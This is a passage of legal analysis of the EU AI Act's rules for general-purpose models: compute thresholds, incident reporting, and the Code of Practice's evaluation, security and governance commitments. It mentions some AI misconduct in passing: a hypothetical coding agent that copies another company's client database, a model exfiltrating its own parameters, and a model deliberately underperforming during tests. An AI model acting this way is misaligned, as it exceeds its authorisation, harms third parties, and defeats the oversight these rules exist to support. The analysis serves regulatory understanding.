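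The Act also recognises that a company may modify someone else's model into a new one, but does not specify when this makes the company a provider. The Commission's general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

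For the model in the calculation, a third is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Halden, an invented company modifying the model, would need the same 20,000 chips for 30 days to reach it, or 500 chips for more than three years. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

Halden may not know how much compute the developer used. If it cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate the amount, it must instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. Halden's threshold would then be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same 20,000 chips would reach in under five days. Customers therefore face a stricter threshold when developers of very large models keep their compute secret.

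The Commission says it uses a fraction because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat large and small models unequally. It gives no evidence for choosing one third. Compute is also only a rough guide to systemic risk, because a short training run aimed at removing a model's refusals could make it more dangerous than a long run on legal documents would. In its general FAQ, the Commission simply tells modifiers that they become providers above one third. A company that read only the FAQ could miss that this threshold is "indicative" and that there is a broader test behind it.

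Under Article 53, a modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. This presumption usually follows from the Act, because the new version's cumulative compute includes the training of the original and so exceeds the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The exception is when the original was below the threshold and had systemic risk only because the Commission designated it.

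### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems. The Commission, in paragraph 103 of its guidelines, reads "system" as "model", so an incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49).

This means the developer of the coding agent that copied another company's client database can no longer rely on the fact that the system belonged to its customer. It is still unclear whether the copying breached obligations that protect fundamental rights.

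In the same paragraph, the AI Office reads the duty more boldly, as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. Its examples include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters, whether by a thief or by the model itself (self-exfiltration). It reasons that such breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55, to mitigate systemic risk and to protect the model.

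A provider could object that the legislature defined serious incidents by their consequences. Copying a model's parameters does not in itself kill anyone or shut down a power station, and it leaves the original intact, so it is doubtful that it counts even as "harm to property". The AI Office has a strong practical argument for its reading, because a report made only after someone has used the stolen model to cause harm comes too late to prevent that harm. A court would have to decide whether this argument is enough to broaden a definition on which fines depend.

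The wording also leaves unclear whether the developer must report that the coding agent copied the database. "Cyberattacks" could mean attacks on the model, attacks by the model, or both. The reference to protecting the model suggests the first meaning, and the reference to systemic risk allows the second. If attacks by the model count, the developer must report the copying as long as the breach was "serious". The Commission does not define that word here or set a deadline for reports.

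### Who should set the thresholds

Article 51(3) of the Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, requires the Commission to amend the systemic-risk threshold by delegated act when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and to add benchmarks in the same way. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act but not guidelines. A provider could therefore object that the Commission has used guidelines to set numbers that needed a more accountable procedure.

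The objection is weak against the 10^23 figure. Article 51(3) concerns the systemic-risk class and gives the Commission no power to define general-purpose models by number, so the Commission could only offer an indicative figure or none. It also calls compute an "imperfect proxy", allows exceptions and says it may change its approach, none of which is typical of binding rules.

The objection is stronger against the rule that a modified systemic-risk model also has systemic risk. In a footnote, the Commission lists only two conditions that currently oblige a provider to notify it. One is the 10^25 threshold, which Parliament and the Council enacted. The other is the one-third threshold for modified models, which the Commission wrote itself. In the few cases where a model meets only the second condition, the guidelines come close to creating a duty, and the Commission would need a better legal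 basis than Article 96.

The statutory figure of 10^25 FLOP has attracted more public criticism than either of the Commission's own figures. About a week before the guidelines came out, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter issued a statement, reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

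One large developer may account for a dozen models, so the number of models can be much higher than the number of providers. But the drafters' concern is understandable, because about 3,200 of the chips in the earlier calculation can reach the threshold in 90 days. A chapter designed for a handful of the richest AI companies could soon apply to much smaller ones.

The drafters asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest it, and explore measures other than compute. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

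In its guidelines, the Commission confirms that the standard for "high-impact capabilities" moves over time. It will compare a contested model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and consider how far it exceeds the 10^25 threshold. A provider just above the threshold, with mediocre benchmark results, therefore has a real argument against classification. But it must comply while the Commission decides, so this is not the quick exit the drafters intended. The guidelines also provide no clear exit for a model that was among the best when its provider notified it but has since fallen behind, because the six-monthly reassessment is only for models that the Commission has designated.

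The Commission has moved slowly on the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief the member states that September. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The AI Omnibus did not change the threshold.

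Raising the threshold would help smaller developers, but it would also remove from the class some models that are dangerous for their size. The Commission would then have to designate those models one by one.

### Whom the guidelines bind

The guidelines create no legal duty for a provider, which matters when a company disputes its status. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and ignores Article 52, the Commission can rely on the Act's presumption, and the developer has to rebut it. If another developer trains a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and writes no documentation, the Commission has to show that the model displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently. A court must apply the Act's 10^25 threshold while it is law, but it may disregard the guidelines' 10^23 figure and one-third rule.

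The guidelines are *self-binding* for the Commission, although paragraph 9 mentions only providers. By publishing how it will apply the Act, the Commission limits its own discretion, as it did in *Expedia* and *Dansk Rørindustri*. How strictly the guidelines bind it depends on the wording of each passage. If Halden modifies the model with all 20,000 chips for 26 days, it uses 29% of the original compute, and the Commission would need a good reason to treat it as a provider. The broader test could provide one, for example if Halden had trained away the model's safeguards. The Commission could then require Halden to comply from then on, but a fine for the earlier period would be hard to defend unless Halden should have seen that its case was exceptional. The exclusion of parent models from the compute count protects developers better, because the Commission states it without a similar qualification,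 though it warns that the list may change.

The guidelines' *weight in court* is modest. *Grimaldi* suggests that a national judge should at least consider them when a case depends on what the AI Act requires. They are less useful in a claim for damages, because the Commission states that they do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. Their reading on early notification will persuade a judge more than their inclusion of stolen parameters among serious incidents, because the first follows the Act closely and the second depends mostly on the Commission's view of what the reporting duty is for.

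Ignoring the guidelines is risky for all providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the first requests for information that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether those models present systemic risk. A developer that rejects the Commission's criteria needs its own test and evidence to support it.

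If Halden ran the chips for 36 days, it would use 40% of the original compute. It could still argue that its changes were minor and that it was not a provider. But if the EU courts treated the guidelines like the gambling recommendation that Belgium tried to challenge, Halden probably could not ask them to annul the one-third rule. It would then have to comply, or refuse and wait for the Commission to take a decision against it.

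## How the Safety and Security chapter reads Article 55

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how providers of the most capable models can test, secure and monitor them. Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over nine months and revised the text after comments from providers and civil society. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their three working groups as risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool.

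The final chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, each divided into measures, with a glossary and four appendices. Signatories, the providers that have signed the Code, promise to carry out the commitments. The Code states that doing so is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act.

### Four duties and ten commitments

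Each of the chapter's ten commitments begins with a line headed "legal text" that cites the provisions behind it. All ten cite Article 55(1), but none specifies which of the four duties in that paragraph it interprets, so readers have to match commitments to duties themselves.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Where the chapter interprets it | What becomes checkable | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
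| Evaluate the model | Commitment 3, Appendix 3 | Outside evaluators take part unless one of two exceptions applies | What is "state of the art" |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Commitments 1–5 and 8 | Four risks that every signatory assesses, with measurable tiers | How much risk is "acceptable" |
| Report serious incidents | Commitment 9 | Deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days | When a cybersecurity breach is "serious" |
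| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Commitment 6, Appendix 4 | A minimum set of attackers to defend against | Whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service |

Commitments 7 and 10 don't fit neatly under any of the four duties. In Commitment 7, signatories promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each model by the time they release it. Article 55 requires reports only about serious incidents. The chapter also cites Article 56(5), which covers reporting by companies that take part in a code. A provider that has not signed could therefore argue that Article 53 requires it to keep its documentation ready for the AI Office, but that it need not send a safety report unless asked.

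Commitment 10 mainly requires signatories to keep records, such as detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and evaluations, for at least ten years after release. They must also publish summaries of their safety documents, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### Evaluation

The Safety and Security chapter mostly favours up-to-date evaluation methods over standardised ones where the two conflict. It commits signatories to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

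The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best methods at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A signatory therefore cannot defend a test merely by showing that its competitors use it. It may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

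The drafters ask for rigorous evaluations instead of standardised tests. An evaluation must accurately measure what it is meant to measure, its results must indicate how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* gives more detailed, non-binding advice on benchmarks and on human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help.

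Appendix 3 requires testers to try to draw out everything the model can do, with methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse it. They must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly during tests. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the appendix treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

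Signatories must also have independent outside experts evaluate the model. This is stricter than the Act, whose recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. The chapter allows two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or than one released before the Code came out. The provider must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The second applies when the provider looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

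The second exception depends on who counts as qualified and independent. If the standard is very high, few evaluators will meet it and more providers can use the exception, but a low standard lets a provider hire a friendly firm. The glossary requires an evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. This requirement is hard to apply to a small firm whose largest customer is the company it tests.

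The AI Office has started to interpret these words. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators, and it published a report on the workshop that October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the participants were broadly positive but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

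### Which risks, and how much of them

Article 55 tells providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" without listing any. Appendix 1 of the chapter names four that every signatory must assess for every model:

- helping people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
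- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks, drawing on examples such as major accidents, threats to privacy and concentration of power, and then decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Providers could judge the same risk differently. For example, one could conclude that its model's effect on public mental health is systemic, while another could decide that it isn't because older models have much the same effect.

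For the four named risks, Measure 4.1 requires "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of risk defined by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A signatory must explain in advance, at least in outline, which safeguards it will need at each tier. It then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people may get around. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if these risks are acceptable.

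The Safety and Security chapter cites only Article 55(1) for Commitment 4, but the word "acceptable" does not appear among the duties in that paragraph. A provider could object that the Act requires it to mitigate risks, not to withhold a model whose risks remain high. The chapter's reading is still more convincing, at least for a severe risk that no available safeguard reduces, because withholding the model is then the only mitigation left.

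The chapter does not set a level of acceptable risk. Each signatory writes its own criteria, applies them to its own test results, and explains why those criteria keep the risk acceptable. Two companies could both be following the Code even if one refuses to release a model that gives biology graduates modest help with a pathogen and the other releases a similar model with a filter.

This design is close to what the leading developers were already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks that tied safeguards to capability thresholds well before the Code. The match is not exact, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, three months before the Code put harmful manipulation on the mandatory list. At the end of July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with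 EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, criticises how much discretion providers have. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office has difficulty comparing their evaluations of biological risk. The paper also finds that evaluations have concentrated on the standard public version of a model and have covered trusted access programmes, in which selected users may get a version with fewer restrictions, less consistently. This second problem seems to come more from what companies do than from the text. The glossary defines "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards, so a signatory that tests only the public version has not assessed everything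 the chapter covers.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects more broadly that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing them. The objection is partly mistaken for signatories, who promise to send the AI Office a detailed justification for releasing each model and an account of how they made the decision, and to keep a record of other key decisions in case it asks. The public sees much less of this, and because each company justifies its decisions in its own terms, the AI Office still lacks a common scale for comparing them.

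The AI Office therefore needs staff who can tell a good justification from a bad one. When the chapter came out, its drafters issued a statement that backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and called for much higher pay for technical specialists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the statement on its website about the Act.

### A model that reaches a new tier

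Suppose Brenta, the invented developer from the earlier example, has signed the Code and plans to release a new model on 1 September 2027. When training begins on 1 March, it notifies the Commission that the model will exceed the compute threshold.

Brenta's first deadline is for approving its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out its tiers, safeguards and internal responsibilities. Measure 1.1 requires Brenta to approve the Framework within four weeks of the notification, so by 29 March, and at least two weeks before release. Brenta must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

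The Framework has three tiers for biological risk. A model is in the second tier if biology graduates who use it score at least 20 percentage points higher on a laboratory planning test than graduates who have only a search engine. The third tier is for models that give similar help to people with no training. Brenta's current model is in the first tier, and its Framework estimates when a later model will go beyond that tier. In May, quick automated tests on the half-trained model suggest that it will go beyond the first tier.

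Brenta now has to plan a full assessment. It cannot skip the outside evaluators by claiming that the new model is similarly safe, because the new model is clearly more capable than the old one. If it leaves a public call open for 20 business days and then gives the evaluators another 20, it needs eight weeks, so the call has to open by 7 July. That schedule leaves no time to choose an evaluator or fix the problems the evaluator finds.

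The graduates using the model score 18 points higher. This is below the threshold, but Brenta has to apply a safety margin because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do. If the margin is five points, Brenta must treat the model as having reached the second tier.

Brenta can still release a model that reaches the tier, but it must first put in place the safeguards its Framework lists for that tier, perhaps a filter on questions about pathogens and training that makes the model refuse them. It must check that these safeguards hold when skilled people try to defeat them, then repeat the whole assessment. If testers still get past the filter and Brenta judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it must not release the model in that form. It could delay release, or restrict access to vetted customers if that would make the risk acceptable. The model has not reached the third tier,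 so Brenta need not add another. A developer with only two tiers would have to add a third before release.

Brenta must give the AI Office its Model Report by 1 September. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. It includes all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Brenta may send the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, if the AI Office has received an interim version and considers Brenta to be acting in good faith.

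The chapter does not require Brenta to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. The release can go ahead on the day the AI Office receives the report, and any objection would come afterwards.

If the model is among Brenta's most capable, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must update it sooner if it has reason to think its explanation no longer holds. That can happen without any change to the model, for instance if researchers develop a better test for biological risk and it casts doubt on the July results.

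### "Adequate" cybersecurity

Commitment 6 requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. Article 55 does not specify which attackers these are. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. According to the glossary, the outside attackers are about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

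The minimum therefore includes defences against a well-funded criminal gang. The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, but signatories must also include "other expected threat actors" and take account of their models' current and future capabilities. A company with one of the most powerful models in the world would therefore find it hard to say that it expected no interest from foreign governments, although it makes that judgement itself.

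The defences listed in Appendix 4 include a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff who could reach the parameters, and a review at least every six months of who and what has access to them. The chapter counts the model itself as a possible insider threat, so the list also includes sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but has to justify the change in its Model Report.

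Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. Under it, the commitment can lapse for an ageing model when somebody else releases a more capable open one. The Safety and Security chapter doesn't explain how to compare a model that is better at chemistry with one that is better at programming.

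### Serious incidents, in days

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 turns this into four deadlines, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
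| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The limits of two, ten and fifteen days resemble those in Article 73 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The drafters could reasonably borrow them, since Articles 55 and 73 both cover serious incidents. The five-day limit has no counterpart in Article 73, and it applies to the category that least fits the Act's definition of a serious incident.

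The first report covers seven points, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory may note that it doesn't yet have some of the information. It sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

This settles most of the earlier disagreement about timing. The developer that sent half a page the same afternoon did enough for the time being, provided it covered the seven points as well as it could. Waiting five weeks for a forensic study made the other developer late, whichever deadline applied.

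The chapter also makes it clearer whether the copied client database was a serious incident. The developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach if its model's involvement led to one, and the measure does not limit this to breaches of the developer's own systems. A coding agent that breaks into another company's server fits that description, so the developer has five days to report the breach if it was serious. Neither the chapter nor the guidelines define "serious" here.

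If the breach was not serious in that sense, the developer still has to consider fundamental rights, for which the reporting limit is 15 days. Under Measure 9.3 it must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was the cause. This helps when the cause is uncertain, but not when the agent's actions are known and the question is whether copying the addresses infringed anyone's obligations.

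The deadline starts only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer might also delay it by not looking for incidents. Measure 9.1 makes this harder by requiring signatories to search police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and others to report problems. Signatories need not report a near miss separately, but a near miss may show that their Framework or Model Report is out of date.

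### The chapter's own rule of interpretation

Recital (i) of the Safety and Security chapter tells signatories to read every commitment in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Lawyers call this purposive interpretation. The chapter treats it as particularly important because AI develops so quickly that a literal reading would soon be out of date.

A company would therefore have trouble exploiting a gap in the wording. Suppose Brenta lets its staff use a new model for months before release and runs no tests in that time, because it has defined its "trigger points" for quick evaluations only by the number of outside users. The chapter lists user access as one possible basis for trigger points, so this might follow the literal wording. But it defeats the purpose of assessing risks throughout development, and the AI Office could say that the trigger points were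 not "appropriate".

The same method can also favour a signatory. Recital (c) makes scrutiny and paperwork proportionate to the risk, and recital (f) recognises more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety. A company that meets a measure's purpose in an unusual way can rely on both.

In the last sentence of recital (i), signatories recognise that the chapter is to be read "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". This wording sets no date limit, so it seems to include guidance written after they signed. It also covers the Commission's guidelines, because the Act treats the AI Office and the Commission as the same body for this purpose.

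If thieves copied the parameters of Brenta's newest model but had not used them, Brenta could repeat the objection to the guidelines, that copying is not one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. It could add that the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing readings, so the five-day limit never began.

This argument is weak for a signatory. Measure 9.3 expressly includes theft of a model's parameters, and the separate five-day limit would almost never apply if theft counted only once somebody had died or a power station had failed. The Commission's guidelines also treat such a theft as reportable, and Brenta has accepted that it must read the chapter in line with them. A provider that has not signed can still rely on the definition alone.

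The sentence has limited force. It is in a recital, where signatories "recognise" a principle, and not in the commitments, where they "commit". It governs how they read the chapter but does not stop them from arguing in court that the AI Office has misread the Act. The Code would give no authority to guidance that contradicted the Act. But where the Act allows several readings, a signatory that claims to follow the Code and rejects the AI Office's reading is in an awkward position.

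Such cases will probably be common. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a Cambridge commentary on the Act, says that many of the most consequential provisions on these models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

### Who interprets the Code

In the same statement, the experts who wrote the chapter proposed that the Commission keep it current through regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office was to publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

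Some of this work now happens in meetings of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and set up to make signatories apply the Code consistently, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* dates the fourth meeting to 17 July 2026. There the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use of models could support monitoring after release and complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Companies can learn a good deal about the AI Office's thinking in such a meeting, but if the AI Office later changes its mind, an oral discussion is poor evidence that it gave a precise assurance.

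The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is the most formal attempt to interpret part of the Code. The study, published on 28 October, covers Commitment 8. Its catalogue entry lists the author as the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

Commitment 8 is about who inside a company manages systemic risk. Article 55 does not mention company organisation, although recital 114 of the Act gives accountability and governance processes as examples of risk management. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities:

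- a board committee or independent body oversees the management of risk;
- executives such as the head of research or of product own the risks that their work creates;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development;
- an internal auditor or similar person gives the board assurance that the system works.

A signatory that divides the work in this way, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to meet the measure. Most of the scheme comes from the "three lines of defence", a model of risk management that the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) also recommends to AI developers. In that profile, the chief risk officer can report directly to the board or its risk committee. Measure 8.1 does not specify whom the officer reports to. A company could appoint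 a chief risk officer who has no research duties but answers to the head of research, and it would be unclear whether that person was independent enough to challenge a release.

The study interprets Commitment 8 and recommends what providers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and deals more briefly with the measures on resources and risk culture. Its legal analysis follows the methods lawyers use for legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose. It also applies two principles of EU law: proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The study notes that the three measures reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries, and it ends with priorities for implementing each measure and a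 detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The study interprets the voluntary Code much as a court would interpret a regulation, whereas a lawyer reading a contract would usually give great weight to the parties' intentions. An argument from *effet utile* tends to favour demanding readings, because a measure that allowed every existing arrangement would have no effect.

The study has little legal force. It is not one of the legal acts in Article 288, and its conclusions are recommendations. Recital (i) probably does not oblige signatories to follow it either, because that recital refers to AI Office guidance "on the AI Act" and the study interprets the Code. The AI Office could argue that Commitment 8 interprets Article 55, so guidance on the commitment is also guidance on the Act. Its case would be stronger if it adopted the checklist in its own name. The workshop report on evaluators is closer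 to the guidance that recital (i) describes, because it gives the AI Office's own views and the Commission links the subject to Article 55(1)(b).

The Commission does not appear to have published a similar study of any other commitment. "Acceptable" risk arguably needs one more than organisational structure does, but it still has no official interpretation beyond the chapter's own text. The AI Office is consulting experts on evaluation, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* also asks for advice on what it calls "embedded" evaluations.

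In practice, a signatory will find the Commitment 8 checklist hard to ignore. If Brenta follows it and the AI Office later objects to how Brenta is organised, Brenta can point out that it did what a Commission publication recommended. Brenta may have to explain any departure from the checklist, and it will not be enough to say that the checklist comes only from a study.

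## What signing the Code changes, and what refusing costs

To sign the Code, a provider emails the AI Office a form signed by someone senior enough to commit the company. There is no deadline, and a company that has not yet released a model can sign too, according to a European Commission FAQ (2025). Signing gives the company another way to prove that it complies with the Act but does not change its duties under it.

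### What a signature does in law

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Suppose the AI Office asks Brenta, the invented developer that has signed the Code, how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks. Brenta can send its Framework and Model Report and show that it did what the Safety and Security chapter describes. The Commission must take that evidence seriously, but it can still find that Brenta fell short of Article 55. It does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity first, because only harmonised standards create one. The European Union confirmed this in recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". (The recital cites Article 54(2), evidently a slip for Article 55(2).)

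Following the chapter is stronger evidence of compliance with the Act for some measures than for others. If Brenta reports a cybersecurity breach on the fourth day, within the chapter's five-day limit, the Commission could hardly call that an undue delay. Following the chapter's procedure proves much less when Brenta decides that a biological risk is "acceptable" under criteria it wrote itself, because those criteria may be poor.

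Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an infringement of the Act. The chapter gives Brenta four weeks after its notification to approve a Framework. If Brenta takes six, it has broken its commitment, but Article 55 does not mention a Framework, so the Commission cannot fine Brenta just for being late. It would have to show that Brenta had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk in the meantime. Sometimes the same conduct breaches both the Code and the Act. A signatory that stays silent for three months about a death its model caused has missed the chapter's deadline. It has also almost certainly breached the duty in Article 55 to report without undue delay, and the Commission could fine it for that breach.

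### The adequacy assessment

In the Commission's interpretation, providers can rely on a code only after an official assessment finds it adequate. The Commission published its opinion on the Code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports the main finding, that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. The Commission also found that the Code has clear objectives and practical tools, such as a form for documenting a model.

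One caveat in the opinion is that the Code contains no formal key performance indicators to measure whether signatories are achieving its objectives. The Act asks for such indicators where appropriate, and the drafters had included some in their second draft. The Commission accepted the Code's reporting commitments as adequate for the time being, so the AI Office depends on documents that signatories write about themselves.

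The Commission also stressed that signing does not replace duties under other EU laws, particularly on copyright. A provider could therefore fully follow the Copyright chapter and still lose a publisher's lawsuit. Finally, the Commission kept the right to reassess the Code.

Digital Policy Alert reported that the AI Board would publish a separate assessment, and the European Commission now states on its website that both it and the Board have confirmed the Code as adequate. The Board was not unanimous. Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns* reported that Belgium voted against the Code on 31 July 2025 because it thought the text did too little for authors and publishers. Belgium had asked for a simpler opt-out from AI training, fair compensation, and a ban on collecting data from websites that distribute illegal content. According to the Belgian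 minister, the Commission acknowledged that the Code might need revising sooner than the law requires.

In 2025 the Act required the AI Office and the Board to assess the Code jointly. Since July 2026 the Commission has assessed it alone, under the new Article 56(6) reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publish the result. A majority of member states could arguably have blocked a future version of the Code under the old text, but now they can only advise against it.

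The Commission called its assessment an opinion, and opinions have no binding force under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. But it has a legal consequence, because on the Commission's reading signatories could not rely on the Code without it. It probably also binds the Commission itself. If Brenta carries out a precise measure in full, the Commission cannot easily object that the measure was too weak, because it has already found that the Code covers the duty. Under the reasoning in *Dansk Rørindustri*, it would first have to revise the assessment or explain why Brenta's case was unusual. It could still find that Brenta had carried out the measure badly.

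### How the AI Office treats signatories and everyone else

In its guidelines, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and says they will benefit from "increased trust". A provider that does not adhere to the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them.

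The Commission's reason for the extra requests is that the AI Office will know less about how a provider that hasn't signed complies. If a company refuses to sign but volunteers as much detail as Brenta does, that reason no longer applies, and the principle of equal treatment would make it hard to justify asking the company for much more.

Refusing to sign the Code does not save much paperwork either, because the AI Office expects all providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively, including those that haven't signed.

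The Commission may also treat commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, "depending on the specific circumstances". It refers only to commitments the provider has implemented, so signing the Code is not enough to qualify.

When the Commission confirmed the Code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission has yet to show how large either benefit is. It was reportedly questioning two companies about safety incidents in November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both have signed the whole Code. Signing may reduce routine questions, but it evidently does not prevent questions after a safety incident.

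### Is the Code the yardstick for everyone?

The guidelines suggest that a provider outside the Code could explain its measures through a gap analysis, which compares them with those in the Code. Suppose Halden, the company that modified another developer's model in the earlier example, now trains a large model of its own and does not sign the Code. In its gap analysis, Halden would state that it uses an internal evaluation team that does not report to the head of research, whereas the Code normally requires independent outside evaluators. It would also state that it reports incidents once its engineers have established the cause, whereas the Code sets fixed deadlines.

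There is a good case that this makes the voluntary Code the standard for everyone. Halden, unlike Brenta, has to explain each point on which it does less than the Code. The officials who read the explanation mostly deal with companies that follow the Code, so they will tend to see its measures as normal and Halden's as departures.

The Commission may also be able to hold Halden to much the same standard under the Act itself, without relying on the Code. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and as more of the leading developers test their models as the Code describes, those tests become better evidence of what the state of the art is.

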